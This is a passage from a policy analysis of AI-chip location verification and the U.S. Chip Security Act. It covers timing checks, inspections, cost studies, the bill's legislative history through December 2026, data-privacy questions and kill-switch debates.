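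Registries go out of date as chips change hands. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where every chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after repeated resales. That organization could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. IAPS's outline would also require owners to report resales and retirements, so that a chip could not disappear while it was legitimately offline.

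The registry and the timing check together identify suspicious chips, which inspectors then have to visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking timing first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper but easier to stage, and a smuggler could now generate it with AI. For air-gapped sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic in-person audits.

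### What an imperfect check is worth

CSET's study is the most thorough assessment of whether verifying the location of chips is worthwhile. It compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, internet addresses and timing. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others were not secure enough, and that some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

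The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much timing and inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. This strongly supports using timing as the routine check and inspections as the follow-up, particularly as the number of chips grows. But the result probably doesn't apply to a smuggler who can fake every reply. Timing would never catch him, so even an occasional successful inspection would find more chips per dollar.

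The comparison also doesn't show whether the better method is worth its cost. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects a net benefit to enforcement because investigators would gain leads and smugglers would face higher costs. It also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. Voltgrid News, relaying CSET's assessment, reports that timing cannot reliably distinguish nearby data centers or show who is using a chip. Feldgoise said the higher costs might deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

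CSET proposes letting companies choose their own method at first, and BIS could impose one after a testing period. Companies could use only methods that meet all four criteria, and two currently do.

The leads' usefulness depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and the check flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Investigators would get 5,750 flags, of which 800, or about one in seven, would be real leads. The work might be manageable, because a bad network route affects every chip in a building, so one visit could clear them all. At the 50% false-alarm rate that Brass and Aarne feared for the vacuum limit, only about one flag in 60 would be real.

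Brass and Aarne compare the check to a spam filter, which people keep using even though skilled spammers get past it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that early signs of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and raise the risk for smugglers. It is reasonable to accept an imperfect check in export enforcement, which according to Feldgoise aims to break up large smuggling rings and could never stop all diversion. BIS now misses so much diversion that even a partial list of missing chips would be an improvement.

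### Whom it deters

The check has a different effect in each of the CNAS report's three settings. A well-known cloud company has little to gain from moving chips illegally and a lot to lose, so almost any check will deter it. Brass and Aarne think even GPS might be enough.

Timing should make the most difference to covert adversaries, who will spend money on cheating but don't want to be caught. Brass and Aarne think it would probably deter them, since they would have to keep every chip's location plausible all the time. That seems right for a large company that wants to keep buying chips. It is less convincing for a shell company set up for one purchase and then abandoned, which loses little if a landmark raises an alarm three months later.

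The check will not deter a state that doesn't mind being found out. The state would have to pay for private lines, key extraction and people to keep the deception running, and it would sometimes make mistakes. But unless chips need an operating license to keep working, a flag does nothing to those the state already has, and the people at risk are the suppliers it needs for the next shipment.

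## How the idea reached Congress, and who would see the data

In October 2023, three months before CNAS published its report, BIS tightened the export controls and invited public comment on technical safeguards in chips that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful AI models. The request was about how buyers use chips. The location of chips became prominent in 2024, in the paper by Brass and Aarne and then in CNAS's December primer.

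Congress took up the idea in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on May 15. Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Foster, sponsored the House bill (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep AI chips out of countries of concern.

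The House bill did not advance until March 2026. By then it had "gained new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), because prosecutors had just indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. On March 26 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, which copies the bill's official history.

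### How much of it came from CNAS

The bill's sponsors credit sources other than "Secure, Governable Chips." The House's select committee on China presented the bill as a response to its own report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its use of Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*. Huizenga cited the AI Action Plan, technical help from the administration and feedback from industry in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Neither the bill as introduced nor a revision from June 2026 mentions CNAS.

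The legislation still closely resembles the think tanks' proposals. The introduced bill directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which are roughly the CNAS report's two main tools. It also included the hope that secure chips would allow looser export rules, the bargain CNAS had proposed. Later versions refer to a "trusted landmark server", a phrase that matches the vocabulary of the IAPS papers, although network researchers used "landmark" long before. The drafters probably knew the think tanks' work, directly or through advocates. But this is an inference from wording, and Foster, who has designed chips, could have supplied some of the same ideas.

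### What the bill would require

The committee's text gives the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The rule would apply to a chip already abroad only when it was next re-exported or transferred. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". In the June revision, that means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds.

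That revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also defines the covered chips. They are the export-controlled AI chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centers. Ordinary CPUs and network switches are exempt, as are all chips inside the United States. The revision lists these kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
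- periodic statements by an American company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The attestations in the bill's second option are statements by a company, not cryptographic signatures from a chip. Commerce must first determine that the company keeps continuous control of the chips, so the option suits a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad. However, eligibility depends on where the company has its headquarters, not on who owns it, and some of Nvidia's American customers have Chinese owners.

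Commerce chooses among the options, and the June revision lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could require pings in Malaysia and accept statements in Norway, or never require pings anywhere. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler with notice could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman is right about the wording, but Commerce could require surprise visits.

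The original bill was much stricter, as the table shows.

| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee text | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can verify whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable | The same, but only as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
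| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information that a chip has the wrong location or user, or that someone has tampered with it | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including signs of tampering | The same, if Commerce decides to require reports |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them | The same as in March |

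Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives first weakened the requirement in July 2025, eight months before the association published its opposition. The draft replaced mandatory location verification with a list of options that began with audits.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed duties don't include running landmark servers, and the money, about $2.4 million a year at full staffing, is slightly less than the low end of Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for a network. The office also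 doesn't estimate what the mechanisms would cost chip companies. Under federal budget law, a condition on an export license doesn't count as a mandate, so the office's finding that private costs fall below the $214 million threshold covers only the cost of supplying information.

### The defense bill

Sponsors of small bills often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted such an amendment in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025) and tried again with the June 2026 revision. By July, lawmakers were moving to add the Chip Security Act to the NDAA, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing called the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*,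 2026).

Lawmakers and advocates said all three measures became more likely to pass in November because of allegations of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was therefore close to passage but not yet law. Congressional leaders had not released the combined text, so it was unclear which version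 of the bill that text would contain.

If the president signs the bill before the end of December, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to impose the first requirement. Any stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030. Commerce could act sooner in both cases.

### Who would see the data

The bill sets no limit on how precisely a chip may be located. It lets Commerce keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product", without confining that location to a country or a radius. Supporters say that the checks would reveal only roughly where a chip is. This is true of the timing checks, which placed Brass and Aarne's Tokyo chip only somewhere within 933 km of Osaka, but an on-site audit starts from a street address.

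The claim is therefore accurate for one of the permitted methods, but it misdescribes what the government could know. Commerce would not have to use its power to keep a record. Rehman wants it to be required to, because a complete record would help enforcement now and perhaps a treaty later. The May 2025 version let Commerce demand information for the record only from companies with an export license or other authorization. The June revision let it ask anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

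For many buyers, BIS already gets a location and a user from the license application. The new part would be a record that BIS keeps up to date as chips are resold. Existing export rules generally treat the end-user as whoever receives and uses the goods, so the record would probably name a cloud company and not its customers. If Commerce interpreted "end-user" more broadly, the record would also show who was renting computing power from whom, which would make it much more sensitive.

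The bill does not specify who would run the landmark servers or store their readings. If the chipmaker did both, BIS might see only the failures. That would keep most of the data from the government but give the chipmaker a detailed view of its customers' operations, and some of Nvidia's largest customers design competing chips. If BIS held the readings, foreign companies and governments would have more reason to object. A third party could hold them instead, as CSET suggests for the chip registry. The June revision leaves the decision to Commerce, which must ask the public how companies should share information securely and explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws.

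What triggers a report matters as much as how precise the location is. The May 2025 bill required a company to report only when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. Under the March text, failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip is enough. A company could then have to report a chip that is offline, or one that is still in Busan as declared but has a slow connection to Seoul, though the text first allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The newer trigger is narrower in one respect, because it no longer covers a chip that has reached the wrong user in a permitted country.

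The June revision gives the data some protection after it is collected. It carries over the confidentiality provision of existing export law, which restricts the public release of licensing and enforcement information but not what BIS may collect. It also requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when developing the stronger mechanisms that may follow the first ones.

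### Back doors and kill switches

China raised the back-door objection before any American law on chip tracking existed. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied the allegation, and in August said its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

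The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that supporters don't want these either and that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it relies on is weaker. Under the June revision, nothing in the act may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity or could hinder its capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) The clause prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to install a kill switch, but it does not plainly forbid Commerce to require one under other export powers or stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily.

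Even so, the clause makes the bill very different from *Secure, Governable Chips*, because the operating licenses that paper proposes are a kind of kill switch. As introduced, the bill would have had Commerce study ways to alter smuggled chips, but the June revision drops that study. Under the revision, the act also can't be used to order location checks that need physical changes to hardware, which rules out mandating the redesigned security module at the center of the CNAS plan. The bill would still provide a way to notice missing chips, but the chips would keep working for a smuggler who ignored the checks.

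That limit reduces the security risk. An intruder who took over the landmark servers could hide diverted chips or raise thousands of false alarms, but could not use the servers to switch off a hospital's computers or a rival's training run. With operating licenses, whoever controlled the licensing server might be able to switch them off.

In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington policy group, compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Clipper would have encrypted phone calls while letting government agencies obtain the keys. The Center says only one commercial phone used it, and political support collapsed over the danger of deliberately weakening security. The history is a fair warning about mandates, but the technical comparison is poor because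 Clipper was designed to give outsiders access to the content of calls. A landmark needs only a signature on a random number, and the chip's secret key and the customer's data stay where they are.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a better argument in November 2026, which was that the mandate would itself give intruders new places to try to get in. Ping-based verification needs new firmware in the security module and an opening in the firewall. A mistake in either could be serious, and a mandate would repeat it at many sites. However, chips already sign attestations, so the addition need not be large, and an owner with an air-gapped cluster could use audits instead if Commerce allowed them. The government's record may be a more tempting target, because foreign intelligence services would be very interested in a current list of where every exported AI chip is and who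 uses it.

### Sales, and who gains from the checks

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wants to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The worry about lost sales is most convincing for chips that American companies may legally sell in China. Faisal notes that Washington still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Under the bill, those chips would need a security mechanism too, and Beijing has already shown that it distrusts chips that might send information to the United States.

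In response, the June revision allows Commerce to waive the requirements, but the conditions are strict enough that a company would be unlikely to get relief just for losing some orders. Commerce must assess foreign competitors' chips every year. To grant a waiver, it must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that its existing export powers have not dealt adequately with the foreign chips. It must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand.

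Some of the bill's backers have no obvious financial stake in it. FDD Action, an advocacy group with hawkish views on China, endorses the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) as a way to make existing controls work. GeoComply, by contrast, sells location checks and would gain from a law that created demand for them. Its paper with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, promotes ping-based verification and describes the chip's private key as "unextractable", but Tee and Happel's warning about key extraction suggests otherwise. GeoComply's commercial interest doesn't make the method wrong, and Nvidia has a larger commercial interest on the other side, but the security of the keys shouldn't be judged on either company's assurances.

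### What became of the six recommendations

CNAS recommended that companies start early on security features, and this recommendation has advanced further than its others. Nvidia did so with Fleet Intelligence before any law required it, though it is unproven whether the report influenced that decision. But Fleet Intelligence is software that uses existing security features, and CNAS also wanted companies to harden the hardware.

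If Congress enacted it, the June revision would carry out parts of three other recommendations. Commerce would have to develop incentives for chip companies and report on whether exports of secured chips could face looser rules. This is weaker than the advance market commitments and flexible licenses that CNAS proposed, because companies would be promised only a study, without access to export markets. Commerce would also support security research where it found this necessary, but the revision does not give NIST the coordinating role or offer a prize for breaking the chips' security.

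The other two recommendations have no counterpart in the bill. The first was the executive order setting up a NIST working group, a much bigger step than the AI Action Plan's advice to explore location verification. The second was a set of common standards with allies, without which a buyer could look for a supplier in an allied country whose chips have no such checks.

The recommendations were based on trading narrower export controls for secure chips, an idea that has had less success than the technology. The defense package would combine the Chip Security Act with the AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal reports would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chip companies would have to accept both the checks and a broad ban.
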